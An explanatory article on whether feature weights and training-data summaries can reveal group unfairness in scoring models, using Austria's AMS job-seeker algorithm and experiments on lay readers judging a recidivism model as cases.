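# Feature weights and training-data summaries as tests for group unfairness in AI models

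## What a global explanation shows and what group unfairness means

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models to score people, for instance on how likely a borrower is to repay or a patient to fall ill. Developers train these models on past cases, called the training data. Each case has features, which are inputs such as age, income and number of missed payments, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The trained model uses a new person's features to predict their outcome. Unfairness to a group such as women or an ethnic minority can come from the training data, the way the model uses it, or both.

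Many researchers are hopeful that a model's weights or training data can show whether it is unfair to a group. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles and sorts their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations let people report on a model's fairness and trace the sources of its unfairness. Many of the claims are vague about how an explanation would achieve the benefit and which notion of fairness is meant. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to name the explanation method and the kind of fairness, so both need defining before we consider any real case.

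### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall and is the same for every person the model scores. A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular person a particular result. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use the terms "dataset-level" and "prediction-level" for the same distinction. They point out that a doctor diagnosing a single patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

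Suppose a letting agency has a model that predicts which applicants for a flat will fall behind on the rent. A global explanation of the model might be "Past missed payments matter most to the predictions, then income." A local explanation might be "This applicant's predicted risk is 70%, mostly because of two missed payments last year." A rejected applicant usually wants the local explanation, while a regulator asking about the model as a whole more often starts with the global one.

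### Four ways to describe a whole model

The simplest models come with a description built in. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, its feature weight, and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the features, the β's are the weights and β₀ is a starting value. A weight's sign gives the direction of the effect, and its size is how much the score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. The size depends on the unit, so recording age in decades instead of years makes the weight on age ten times as large, even though the model is equivalent.

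Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, passes this sum through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. The weights then act on the odds, meaning the probability that the outcome occurs divided by the probability that it does not. Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* shows that raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds by exp(β), where β is the feature's weight. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds, which would raise an applicant's predicted risk from 50% to about 67%, or from 2% to about 4%. The weight still gives the direction and size of a feature's effect, but readers will misjudge the size if they take it for a change in percentage points rather than in odds.

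Murdoch and colleagues describe the use of such a weight in the lawsuit Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard. Harvard's research office fitted a logistic regression to admissions records and found a weight of −0.418 for applicants who were Asian and not from low-income families. This weight multiplies the odds of admission by about 0.66, compared with an applicant who has the same values for every other feature in the model. The plaintiffs' expert built on this analysis and argued that the university was using race unfairly. When Harvard's expert accounted for additional variables, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The sign and size of a weight depend on which other features the analyst includes in the model.

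Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, and neural networks have no single weight for each feature, so analysts describe them by changing the inputs and observing the outputs. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026), a handbook chapter, explains one such method, permutation importance. The analyst first measures the model's error on a set of cases, preferably ones the developer held back from training. To measure the importance of age, the analyst then shuffles the ages at random among the applicants, leaving their other features, such as income and payment history, unchanged. The analyst runs the same model on the shuffled cases and measures the error again. The importance of age is the difference or the ratio between the two errors. The analyst then restores the original ages and shuffles the next feature.

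Suppose the letting agency's model is wrong about 15% of applicants, and about 21% once age is shuffled. The importance of age is then 6 percentage points as a difference, or 1.4 as a ratio. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), call the ratio "model reliance". A value of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error rate. The value can fall below 1 when a model has a relationship backwards, so that random values cause fewer errors than the true ones. Permutation importance doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, so the score would be 1.4 whether the model marked down the young or the old. Shuffling also produces impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of rental history, so the scores of closely correlated features can mislead.

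SHAP values start from a single prediction. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between one person's prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose an applicant has two features, a record of missed payments and a low income, and the average predicted risk is 20%. If only the missed payments are known, and income is filled in with values drawn from the data, the model's average prediction is 50%. If only the low income is known, it is 30%, and if both are known, it is 70%. Missed payments therefore add 30 points if they come first and 40 points if they come after income, so their SHAP value is the average, 35 points. Income adds 10 or 20 points, so its SHAP value is 15. The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between this applicant's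 predicted risk and the average.

The number of combinations grows rapidly as features are added. With 20 features, there are more than half a million for each feature and each person, so software estimates the values. The same arithmetic can divide a gap between two groups among the features.

A SHAP value has a sign, and it is a local explanation. To turn many of them into a global score, common software drops the signs and takes the average size over all n people:

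importance of a feature = (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|) / n

where φ₁ is the feature's SHAP value for the first person, and so on. Dropping the signs prevents a feature that adds 35 points for one applicant and subtracts 35 for another from averaging out at zero. It also removes the direction, so the familiar bar chart of average SHAP values gives size alone. A plot with one dot for each person's value keeps the signs.

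Averaging also hides whether a feature matters to many people or only a few. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, all of whom relied on this ranking somewhere in their work. They then compared several ways of summarising the same SHAP values from a model trained on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher average score than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43) because a few people with very large values pulled the average up. But capital gains ranked among the three most influential features for only 20% of the people in the data, compared with 34% for working hours.

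A partial dependence curve shows the direction, size and shape of a feature's effect on the model's predictions, measured on the same scale as the predictions. To draw one for age, the analyst sets every applicant's age to 25, leaves their other features alone and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for 26, 27 and so on gives a curve of average predicted risk against age. A feature with categories has one average for each category. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses the example of a model of bicycle rentals, where the analyst treats every day in the records as a summer day, then as a winter day.

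A partial dependence curve is still an average, so if a feature raises the prediction for half the people and lowers it for the other half, the two effects can cancel and leave a flat line. Molnar suggests drawing separate curves for subgroups. In a model that predicts the sex of penguins from their measurements, greater body mass makes "female" less likely for Adélie penguins but hardly matters for Chinstraps, and a single curve for all species obscures this difference. Like permutation importance, partial dependence can also create impossible people, because it sets everyone's age to 25 regardless of their rental history.

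### Reading a summary of the training data

The other kind of overview describes the cases a model learned from. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, that answers a long list of questions about the dataset's contents and origin. Four readings of such a summary matter most for unfairness between groups.

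The simplest summary of training data is each group's share of it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that men make up 68% of the well-known Adult dataset. Women are about half of the adult population, so they are underrepresented if the model is meant for all adults. Calculating these shares requires a record of who belongs to which group, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that most institutions that audit their models have incomplete records. Some institutions never collected the information, others have inconsistent records, and some people decline to give it. In some settings, this information is missing more often for one group than another, which distorts the shares.

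Groups can also differ in how often they carry each label. In the Adult data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the high-income label. Splitting the same people by marital status shows a larger gap, 45% of the married against 7% of the others, so the size of the gap depends on which attribute the analyst chooses. A difference in label rates can have two causes. The groups may differ in their base rates, meaning how often the outcome actually occurs in each group. Or the labels may be wrong more often, or in a more damaging direction, for one group, which Ceccon and colleagues call label bias. They give the example of arrest records, where crime data are skewed against Black Americans because the police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. In their experiments, they simulate label bias by switching a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable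 ones.

A table of counts does not show how people came to be in the data. The letting agency has payment records only for applicants it accepted, so anyone its staff used to turn away is missing, and a group they often turned away is represented mainly by its safest members. Gebru and colleagues' questions cover this kind of problem. They include whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set, how the collectors drew it, and whether people reported the information themselves or someone inferred it.

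What happened to people before the label was recorded also matters. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model built on 14,199 pneumonia patients in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Patients with asthma are actually at greater risk, but the hospitals had treated them aggressively and successfully. The data included the outcomes but not the reason for them.

The last reading compares the data with the population that the model will score. People often settle this by calling a dataset "representative". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) follows the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller in treating the word as vague until someone specifies the sampling method. It also recommends stating the original population and the purpose of the sampling. The Adult data may give a good picture of some American workers in 1994, but Okeson and colleagues note that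 $50,000 then was worth about $92,500 in 2021. A model that learned from these records and scores incomes today therefore uses an outdated line between high and low incomes, even if who does which job has not changed.

### Direct use, outcome gaps and error gaps

"Unfair to a group" has several meanings that come apart in practice. The narrowest is direct use. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A model makes direct use of it if the result changes when only that attribute changes. Writing f for the model and x for all the other features, there is direct use of sex if, for some x,

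f(x, woman) ≠ f(x, man).

The idea is close to what lawyers call direct discrimination or disparate treatment. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) contrasts this with indirect discrimination or disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. A model that never receives the protected attribute cannot use it directly. It may still receive a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. For example, a first name on a job application carries information about the applicant's sex. Ceccon and colleagues measure the combined strength of the proxies in a dataset by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from all the other features. More accurate guesses indicate stronger proxies.

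An outcome gap is a difference between groups in how often their members receive a given result, whatever the cause. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often the model is wrong about their members. Both are differences in rates, so they are measured by counting cases rather than by looking inside the model.

Suppose the letting agency accepts every applicant for a trial year to learn who falls behind on rent. It records the model's predictions but doesn't act on them. A "flag" is a prediction that the applicant will fall behind.

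| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and fell behind | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but paid on time | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, but fell behind | 10 | 4 |
| Not flagged, and paid on time | 40 | 76 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

In the formulas below, P(flag | A) is the share of group A that the model flags. Any other condition after the vertical bar limits the calculation to people who also meet that condition.

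**Equal selection rates**, also called demographic parity, would mean that there is no outcome gap:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

The model flags 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B, an outcome gap of 30 percentage points.

**Equal false positive rates** concern only the people who paid on time, and compare how often the model flagged them anyway:

P(flag | paid on time, A) = P(flag | paid on time, B)

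The model flagged 10 of the 50 tenants in group A who paid on time (20%) and 4 of the 80 in group B who did (5%). It was four times as likely to wrongly flag a reliable tenant from group A as one from group B.

**Equal precision**, or predictive parity, begins from the flags and compares how often they are right:

P(fell behind | flag, A) = P(fell behind | flag, B)

In group A, 40 of the 50 flags are right, and in group B 16 of the 20. Precision is 80% in both.

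With the same predictions, the two groups therefore fare equally by one measure and unequally by the other two, so each side of a dispute could cite a correct figure. The agency can say that a flag means the same thing whoever receives it, while reliable tenants from group A can say that they bear far more of the mistakes.

The agency could equalize the false positive rates by flagging more of group B's reliable payers, but this would lower the group's precision. The model catches 40 of the 50 people who fall behind in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B, so its true positive rate is 80% in both. If that rate stays the same and group B's false positive rate rises to 20% to match group A's, group B will have 16 wrong flags and 16 right ones, and its precision will drop to 50%. Anderson and Visweswaran give the general result as part of what researchers call the impossibility theorem. When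 base rates differ, a model cannot have both equal precision and equalized odds, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If both rates are equal, the group with the higher base rate has more right flags for every wrong one, so its precision must be higher. Equal false positive rates and equal precision are then possible together only if the model catches a smaller share of the real cases in the group with the higher base rate, or in special cases such as a model that raises no false alarms.

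The choice of measure therefore depends on which mistake does the harm. For medical screening, where the danger is a missed disease, Anderson and Visweswaran favour equalized odds and above all equal true positive rates, with precision as a second check if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. They think equal selection rates rarely suit medicine or criminal justice, because groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. This is reasonable if the recorded outcomes are sound. Where label bias has raised one group's recorded rate, there is less reason to disregard a gap in selection rates. The error measures also become less reliable, because they count a prediction as wrong only when it disagrees with the label.

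## Austria's job-seeker score: a published weight against women

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced a computer system that would predict each unemployed person's chance of finding work and help advisers decide what support to offer. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written for Synthesis Forschung, the company that built the system, describes the method and prints one of its formulas in full. The formula subtracts 0.14 from every woman's score, and another 0.15 from the scores of women, but not men, who have care duties.

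The model uses sex directly as a feature, and a reader can see the direction of its effect without running a test. It is harder to tell whether women would have been worse off as a result.

### Who would have got support

The system predicted a person's chance of having at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months (short-term) and at least 180 days in the next two years (long-term). People with a short-term chance above 66% went into a high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% went into a low group, and everyone else went into a middle group. Kontrast.at, an Austrian news site that cites papers for the AMS board, puts the average number of unemployed people in 2017 at 340,000, of whom about 50,000 would have been in the high group, 170,000 in the middle and 120,000 in the low group.

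AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter to Austria's ombud for equal treatment, describes the plans for each group. People with high chances would get a light service, and the management wanted to keep them out of longer courses, which it thought would prolong their unemployment. People in the middle would get more of an adviser's time. People with low chances could choose between AMS advisers and outside centres that offered at least twice as much individual attention. In a text on explaining the system to clients, AMS said the outside centres would free its advisers' time for the middle group.

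Accounts differ on how much the low group stood to lose. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020), an analysis of the official documents, reports that both the high and low groups would get fewer support measures, because in AMS's experience expensive programmes did little to raise their chances of being hired. PPC Land, a marketing trade site that covered the later court case, reports that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialist training. PPC Land's account is more specific and draws on court documents, so people with low scores probably lost access to the most expensive courses rather than to help in general. On either account, people who wanted expensive training were best off in the middle group.

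### The weight as a probability

The published formula is a logistic regression for the short-term prediction. Its weights are relative to a base case, which is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, no care duties and no health impairment. He works in services, lives in a district with a favourable labour market, has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not registered as unemployed in that time.

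| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value (the base case) | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30–49; aged 50 or over | −0.13; −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country; of a non-EU country | +0.16; −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school; higher school or university | +0.28; +0.01 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Job in production | +0.17 |
| In work for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
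| Registered as unemployed in one; two; three or four of those years | +0.65; +1.19; +1.98 |
| An earlier spell of unemployment of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier AMS measures: supportive; training; subsidised job | −0.57; −0.21; −0.43 |
| District labour market of type 2; 3; 4; 5 | −0.34; −0.18; −0.83; −0.82 |

The base case has a score of 0.10, which corresponds to a 52% chance of work. A woman with the same record has a score of −0.04 and a 49% chance. If she has care duties, her score falls to −0.19 and her chance to 45%, while a man with care duties stays at 52%. AMS told the ombud that it treated the sexes differently because its regressions had found an effect of care duties on women's employment but not on men's.

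A man whose chance is just over 66% has odds of 0.66 to 0.34 and log-odds (the natural logarithm of that ratio) of about 0.66. An otherwise identical woman without care duties has log-odds of about 0.52, which is a chance of 62.8%. The deduction puts her in the middle group while he is in the high group, so she has better access to support than he does.

The same thing happens to any woman whose male counterpart has a chance between 66% and about 69%, or up to about 72% if she has care duties. A woman whose counterpart is far from a threshold would be in the same group with or without the deduction.

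Near the bottom threshold, a lower score has the opposite effect. Holl and colleagues did not print the long-term formula, but suppose it also had a weight of −0.14 for women. A man with a chance of exactly 25% would stay in the middle group. An otherwise identical woman would have a chance of about 22.5%, so she would be put in the low group and would not get the expensive training. A negative weight can therefore help some women and harm others, depending on which threshold they are near.

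The −0.14 is also only one weight from one of the model's 96 versions. AMS had a version for each combination of two predictions, four populations and twelve points in time. The populations were people with a complete four-year record, young people, migrants and people with fragmented careers. The points in time ran from the first day of unemployment to the 48th month. The −0.14 comes from the short-term prediction for people with a complete record who have just registered. AMS told the ombud that in cases of long unemployment women gained points instead of losing them, because after a certain time they found work more often than the base group. Readers couldn't have learned from the printed formula alone that the sign changed.

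### From one weight to a gap between groups

The weight compares a woman with a man who has the same record, but women and men as groups have different records. For a linear score, the effect of those differences is easy to calculate. Call the weight for women γ and the other weights β₁, β₂ and so on:

score = β₀ + γ × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Averaging this over all women gives β₀ + γ plus each other weight times the women's average for that feature. The average over all men is the same without γ, and with the men's averages. Subtracting one from the other removes β₀:

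women's average score − men's average score = γ + β₁(x̄₁ for women − x̄₁ for men) + β₂(x̄₂ for women − x̄₂ for men) + …

Here x̄₁ is a group's average for the first feature. For a yes-or-no feature, such as a health impairment, the average is the share of the group that has it. In a logistic regression the scores are log-odds, so the result is a gap in average log-odds.

The next table uses four of the published weights with invented shares of women and men. It assumes that the groups are alike in everything else.

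| Feature | Weight | Women | Men | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 100% | 0% | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 | 40% | 0% | −0.06 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 10% | 30% | +0.13 |
| Long earlier spell | −0.80 | 20% | 40% | +0.16 |
| Total | | | | +0.09 |

Two deductions apply only to women, yet the women's average score is higher than the men's because the men in this example have more health problems and more long spells of unemployment.

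It would not take large differences to produce such a reversal with the real weights. The largest of them, +1.98, goes to people who registered as unemployed in three or four of the past four years, presumably because many of them lose and find work every year. If the share of people with that record were about seven percentage points higher among women than among men, this alone would cancel the −0.14. The weights therefore supply half of the calculation, and the other half is the distribution of features among the women and men whom the model scores. (Models that are not simple sums need a more elaborate method to divide up a gap.)

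Even the complete calculation gives only a difference in averages, and support depended on whose scores crossed a threshold. AMS told the ombud that unemployed women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in both of the others, especially the high one. A difference in averages can't show that women were bunched in the middle while men were more spread out. If the middle group did get the most support, this pattern favoured women overall, although it doesn't show how often the model was wrong about them.

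### A test on young job seekers

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) describe their evaluation of the system's fairness as the first on real data. They used survey answers and administrative records for 678 people under 25 who registered as job seekers in Vienna between April and September 2014. The system did not exist yet, so advisers had decided on these people's support without it, and the researchers could see who had found work. They rebuilt the AMS model for young adults from its published figures and tested its short-term predictions, using the 66% threshold, on the 30% of people held out for evaluation.

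The model put women in the high group more often than men, by 19 percentage points. Women in the sample did find work more often, but only by 9 points, so the model roughly doubled the real difference. It was also more likely to make a harmful mistake about women, putting them in the high group when they didn't go on to find work, so that they would have missed out on support they needed. The rate of these false positives was 19 points higher for women than for men. The opposite mistake, giving support to someone who was going to find work anyway, would have been more common among men.

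The model for young adults has its own weights, so this result doesn't show that the published −0.14 pointed the wrong way. In Achterhold and colleagues' reconstruction, the young-adult model's weight for women is +0.20, which matches the direction of the outcome gap. The same model has a weight of −1.05 for care duties, applied only to women, so a young woman with a child had a large net deduction and a young woman without one had a bonus. A footnote describes these weights as base-ten logarithms, whereas the −0.14 is on the natural-log scale. The footnote may be wrong, since on a base-ten scale care duties would cut a woman's odds by about 90%. Either way, comparing the signs of the two models' weights is safer than comparing their sizes.

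The weights could not have shown the error gap, because measuring it required records of who actually found work. The sample was also small. The published rates imply that, of some 203 test cases, the model put only about 20 people in the high group, nearly all of them women, so a few different outcomes would have changed the figures a lot. Only half of the people in the high group found work, compared with the 73% that the AMS documentation reported for this model. This suggests that either the model or the reconstruction did not fit young people in Vienna very well.

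The formula is also only a simplified version of the real system, which sorted people into cells by their combination of features. AMS never published the exact procedure. Achterhold and colleagues had no official record of health impairments or care duties, so they used people's own survey answers about their health and number of children. They studied sex but not citizenship.

The study's most serious limit is that AMS may have classified young people by a fixed rule instead of by their scores. AMS told the ombud that it placed everyone under 25 in the middle group because Austria guarantees them training, and training slides from AMS (2020) also list young people among those classified by a fixed rule. If AMS kept to that rule, none of the errors in the study would have caused a young woman to lose support. The study is good evidence that a model of this kind can be wrong about women and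 men at different rates, but weak evidence of what the Austrian system would have done to women in general.

Achterhold and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce the gaps. The most effective one adjusted the finished predictions separately for women and men, which cut the gap in placement from 19 points to 2 and the gap in false positive rates from 19 to 4. Accuracy fell from 67% to 64%, and the share of people in the high group who found work fell from 50% to 38%. This adjustment uses people's sex directly, so a rule that banned the model from using sex would also ban this way of evening out its mistakes.

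### "Harsh reality" and the critics' reply

AMS defended the weights as a record of how the labour market treats people. It told the ombud that women and older people scored lower because the data showed that, in most situations, they found work less often. When the ombud asked why young Austrian men were the base case, AMS replied, correctly, that the choice made no difference to anyone's result. If women were the base case, the starting value would be −0.04 and men would get a bonus of 0.14, but every prediction would be the same.

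AMS also cited the score's accuracy. At least 80% of the people it placed in the high group at the start of their unemployment went on to meet the short-term target, and at least 85% of those in the low group failed to meet the long-term one. AMS had chosen the 66% and 25% thresholds to reach these rates. But the rates combine women and men, so the score could still be wrong more often for one sex than the other.

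The defence has some force. If women find work less often than men with the same record, a model without sex as a feature would overestimate women's chances and move some of them from the middle group into the high group, where they would get less support. Deleting the −0.14 weight would have made the formula look fairer but could have left those women worse off.

Allhutter and colleagues reply that the system does not describe the labour market neutrally, because AMS and its contractor chose the data sources, features and methods, and these choices reflect the two organisations' values and aims. They argue that the system presents unemployment as a matter of personal characteristics and leaves out its wider economic causes.

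The short-term model's label counts 90 days of work as a success, whether in a permanent job or several temporary ones. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women's re-employment rate could be higher because they take more short-term jobs. If so, the model would place them in the high group because of jobs that soon end, and they would be denied support.

A second problem is that the people in the training data had already received support. As Achterhold and colleagues point out, the score therefore estimates a person's chance of finding work if advisers keep giving help as they did before, not their chance without help. The pneumonia records had the same flaw, since asthma looked protective only because hospitals had treated it so well. If AMS had long given women effective support, their scores would partly reflect that support, and cutting it because of a high score would undermine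 the prediction.

Even if AMS was right that its weights were accurate, it could still lack a good reason to allocate training by them. To have one, it would need to know how much each person would gain from a course, which is different from their chance of finding work.

AMS was less convincing on citizenship, which is probably a proxy for ethnic origin. It told the ombud that citizenship was not a matter of equal treatment, because ethnic origin does not follow from it directly and the three groups "Austria", "EU" and "non-EU" are too broad to reveal it even indirectly. But it would be surprising if even groups this broad carried no information about ethnic origin. The printed formula puts non-EU citizens 0.21 below citizens of other EU countries with the same record, a larger difference than the one between women and men.

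The court case that followed was about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was due to become compulsory for advisers. The authority argued that AMS had no sufficiently specific legal basis for this kind of profiling, and that the scores could amount to automated decisions about individuals, which EU law restricts. The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS in December 2020, but three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, set that ruling aside. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* in May 2022 that AMS still planned to introduce profiling nationwide.

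On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers kept full authority and could override it. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Sex discrimination was not the deciding issue, so the ruling does not settle whether the deduction for women was lawful.

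The victory came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had to delete all its work on the project in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said AMS would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

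## Can readers spot racial bias in a recidivism model?

Anyone who could read the Austrian formula could see that it deducted points from women. But most people a model scores are not statisticians, and a global explanation is a weak safeguard if only specialists can use it. Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment on how lay readers interpret such explanations. They showed people a recidivism model, which predicts whether a defendant will commit another offence, and asked how fair its predictions were.

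### A model with a small racial penalty

The records came from Broward County in Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. ProPublica was judging fairness by false positive rates and Northpointe by precision.

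Dodge and colleagues trained their own logistic regression on data about the county's Black and white defendants, rather than testing COMPAS itself. The model's inputs were race, age, number of prior convictions, seriousness of the charge and whether the person had juvenile convictions. Its predictions were correct about 67.1% of the time.

The model's weight for being Black was 0.177, which multiplies the predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.19. A white defendant with a predicted risk of 50% would have had a predicted risk of about 54% if Black. The researchers then altered the training data with a published method for reducing bias and retrained the model. The weight on race fell to −0.036, and accuracy rose slightly, to 67.6%.

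In the model trained on the raw data, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction in 23 cases, about 2% of those tested. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, but it is direct use in the sense defined earlier. All 23 were close calls, with the model's confidence averaging 52% and never exceeding 54%, as expected from the small weight on race.

### Four explanations of one prediction

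In September 2018 the researchers recruited 160 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw either the raw-data model or the corrected one, with one of four styles of explanation, which put about 20 workers in each combination. The researchers asked the workers to imagine the software was helping a judge decide on bail.

In the published example, the raw-data model predicted that a Black woman aged 18–29 would reoffend. She faced a minor charge and had a juvenile record but no other prior convictions.

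| Style | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Weights (global) | "+" beside African-American and "0" beside Caucasian; "++++" beside ages 18–29 and "+" beside 30–39 |
| Training data (global) | 55% of African-American and 40% of Caucasian people in the data reoffended, as did 58% of those aged 18–29 and 49% of those aged 30–39 |
| What would change the result (local) | The prediction would have been "not likely to reoffend" if she had been Caucasian, or if she had been older than 39 |
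| Matching cases (local) | The data contained 10 people with the same features, and 6 of them reoffended |

The researchers rounded the weights to eleven levels and showed each level as a row of plus or minus signs. The training-data style gave the percentage of people with each trait whose recorded outcome matched the prediction. If the model predicted that a defendant would not reoffend, for example, this was the percentage who did not reoffend. Both global styles showed the same list for every defendant, with asterisks marking that defendant's own traits.

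The two global styles give very different impressions of how much race matters. A single plus sign suggests a slight effect, while 55% against 40% looks like a large one. The odds ratio is about 1.8 in the data, compared with 1.19 in the model. The percentages don't adjust for the other features, so if the Black defendants in the data were younger or had more convictions, the gap would include those effects too. A reader could easily mistake this difference in recorded outcomes for the size of the model's racial penalty.

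### How participants rated the predictions

Each participant predicted the outcome for six defendants. After each prediction, they saw the software's prediction and its explanation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. In two of the six cases, the raw-data model's prediction depended on the defendant's race, although such cases made up only about 2% of the test data.

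The table gives the main results. F compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the variation left over, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

| Comparison | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected model against raw-data model | 4.65 | 0.03 |
| Cases that turned on race against other cases | 103.25 | below 0.001 |
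| Whether the gap between those cases varied across the four styles | 2.35 | 0.07 |
| The same gap, "what would change the result" against weights | 5.14 | 0.02 |

Participants rated the corrected model as fairer than the raw-data one, and they rated cases where the prediction depended on race as much less fair than the others. This gap was wider with the local explanations, so they did more to expose the individual predictions that depended on race. But the evidence for this is modest, because the overall test of the four styles fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the only clear difference between any two styles was the last one in the table.

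Local explanations could still plausibly have an advantage. A reader of the weights has to add up the plus and minus signs to work out whether race decided the prediction for a particular defendant, while a reader of the third style gets the answer in one sentence.

Race may not be the only reason for the low ratings, however, because the cases in which race decided the prediction were also the most borderline. Readers of the matching-cases explanations also rated these cases as much less fair, even though those explanations did not single out race. The explanations could show only that a bare majority of similar people had reoffended, so these readers may have been objecting to weak evidence rather than to racial bias.

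At the end of the session, participants gave their views on using race to predict crime and on using machine learning in decisions. A third of them (33.1%) thought using race was fair or had no firm view, and this group did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the corrected one. Learning that a different race would have changed the result lowered fairness ratings only among people who objected to using race (F = 2.59, p = 0.05 for the interaction).

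People who already trusted machine learning gave higher ratings when they saw a global explanation. Dodge and colleagues found a clear difference when they compared weights with matching cases (p = 0.01), but not for the training-data percentages (p = 0.10). Publishing a model's weights may therefore reassure the people who were already least worried.

Both findings about prior views warrant some caution. Participants stated their views after giving their ratings, so the experiment could have influenced those views. The researchers also started with many possible interactions and removed those that were not significant, which makes chance findings more likely.

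In their written reasons, only a few participants questioned the training data, and almost all of those had seen one of the two styles based on data. Some others judged the software by their general opinion of such systems, and one was reassured simply because it used a "large data set".

### Ratings are not detection

Deck and colleagues distinguish perceived fairness, which is a person's attitude, from formal fairness, which means meeting a mathematical criterion such as equal false positive rates. Dodge and colleagues measured perceived fairness with a question that had no correct answer. No participant compared the two models or had to say which one was biased.

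The corrected model may still be unfair in the formal sense. A race weight near zero means the model makes little or no direct use of race, but it could still wrongly flag Black defendants more often because of their age or recorded convictions. None of the four explanations gave error rates for the two groups, so no reader could have found a gap in those rates from the explanations alone.

The results may also understate people's ability to spot racial bias. The participants were not judges or auditors, and a racial penalty of at most four percentage points is easy to miss. A larger weight on race might have produced clearer results.

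### Judging a model by its training data

*Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) gave readers much more information about the data. It provided short answers, written for ordinary users, to datasheet questions from Gebru and colleagues. The answers covered how the developers collected the data, who was in it, what it was suitable for and what problems it had.

Twenty-seven people, nine of whom had experience with machine learning, each saw these explanations for four imaginary systems. The explanations for the bail decision and facial expression recognition systems contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples and very uneven numbers of men and women or of racial groups. The data for the university admissions and speaker recognition systems were fairly balanced.

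The median fairness score was 22.5 for the systems with balanced data and 17.5 for those with warning signs, on a scale from 4 to 28 (p = 0.00008). Trust also fell, from 31 to 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42. The scores did not differ significantly by expertise. In interviews, 18 of the 27 participants named the demographic breakdown as the most influential part of the explanation.

Based on these numbers, lay readers seem to notice a lopsided dataset when someone shows it to them. But the warning signs always appeared with the same two systems, one that recommends bail and one that reads faces. People may dislike the idea of such software whatever its training data, and the study could not rule this out because it had no comparison group that saw the four systems without explanations.

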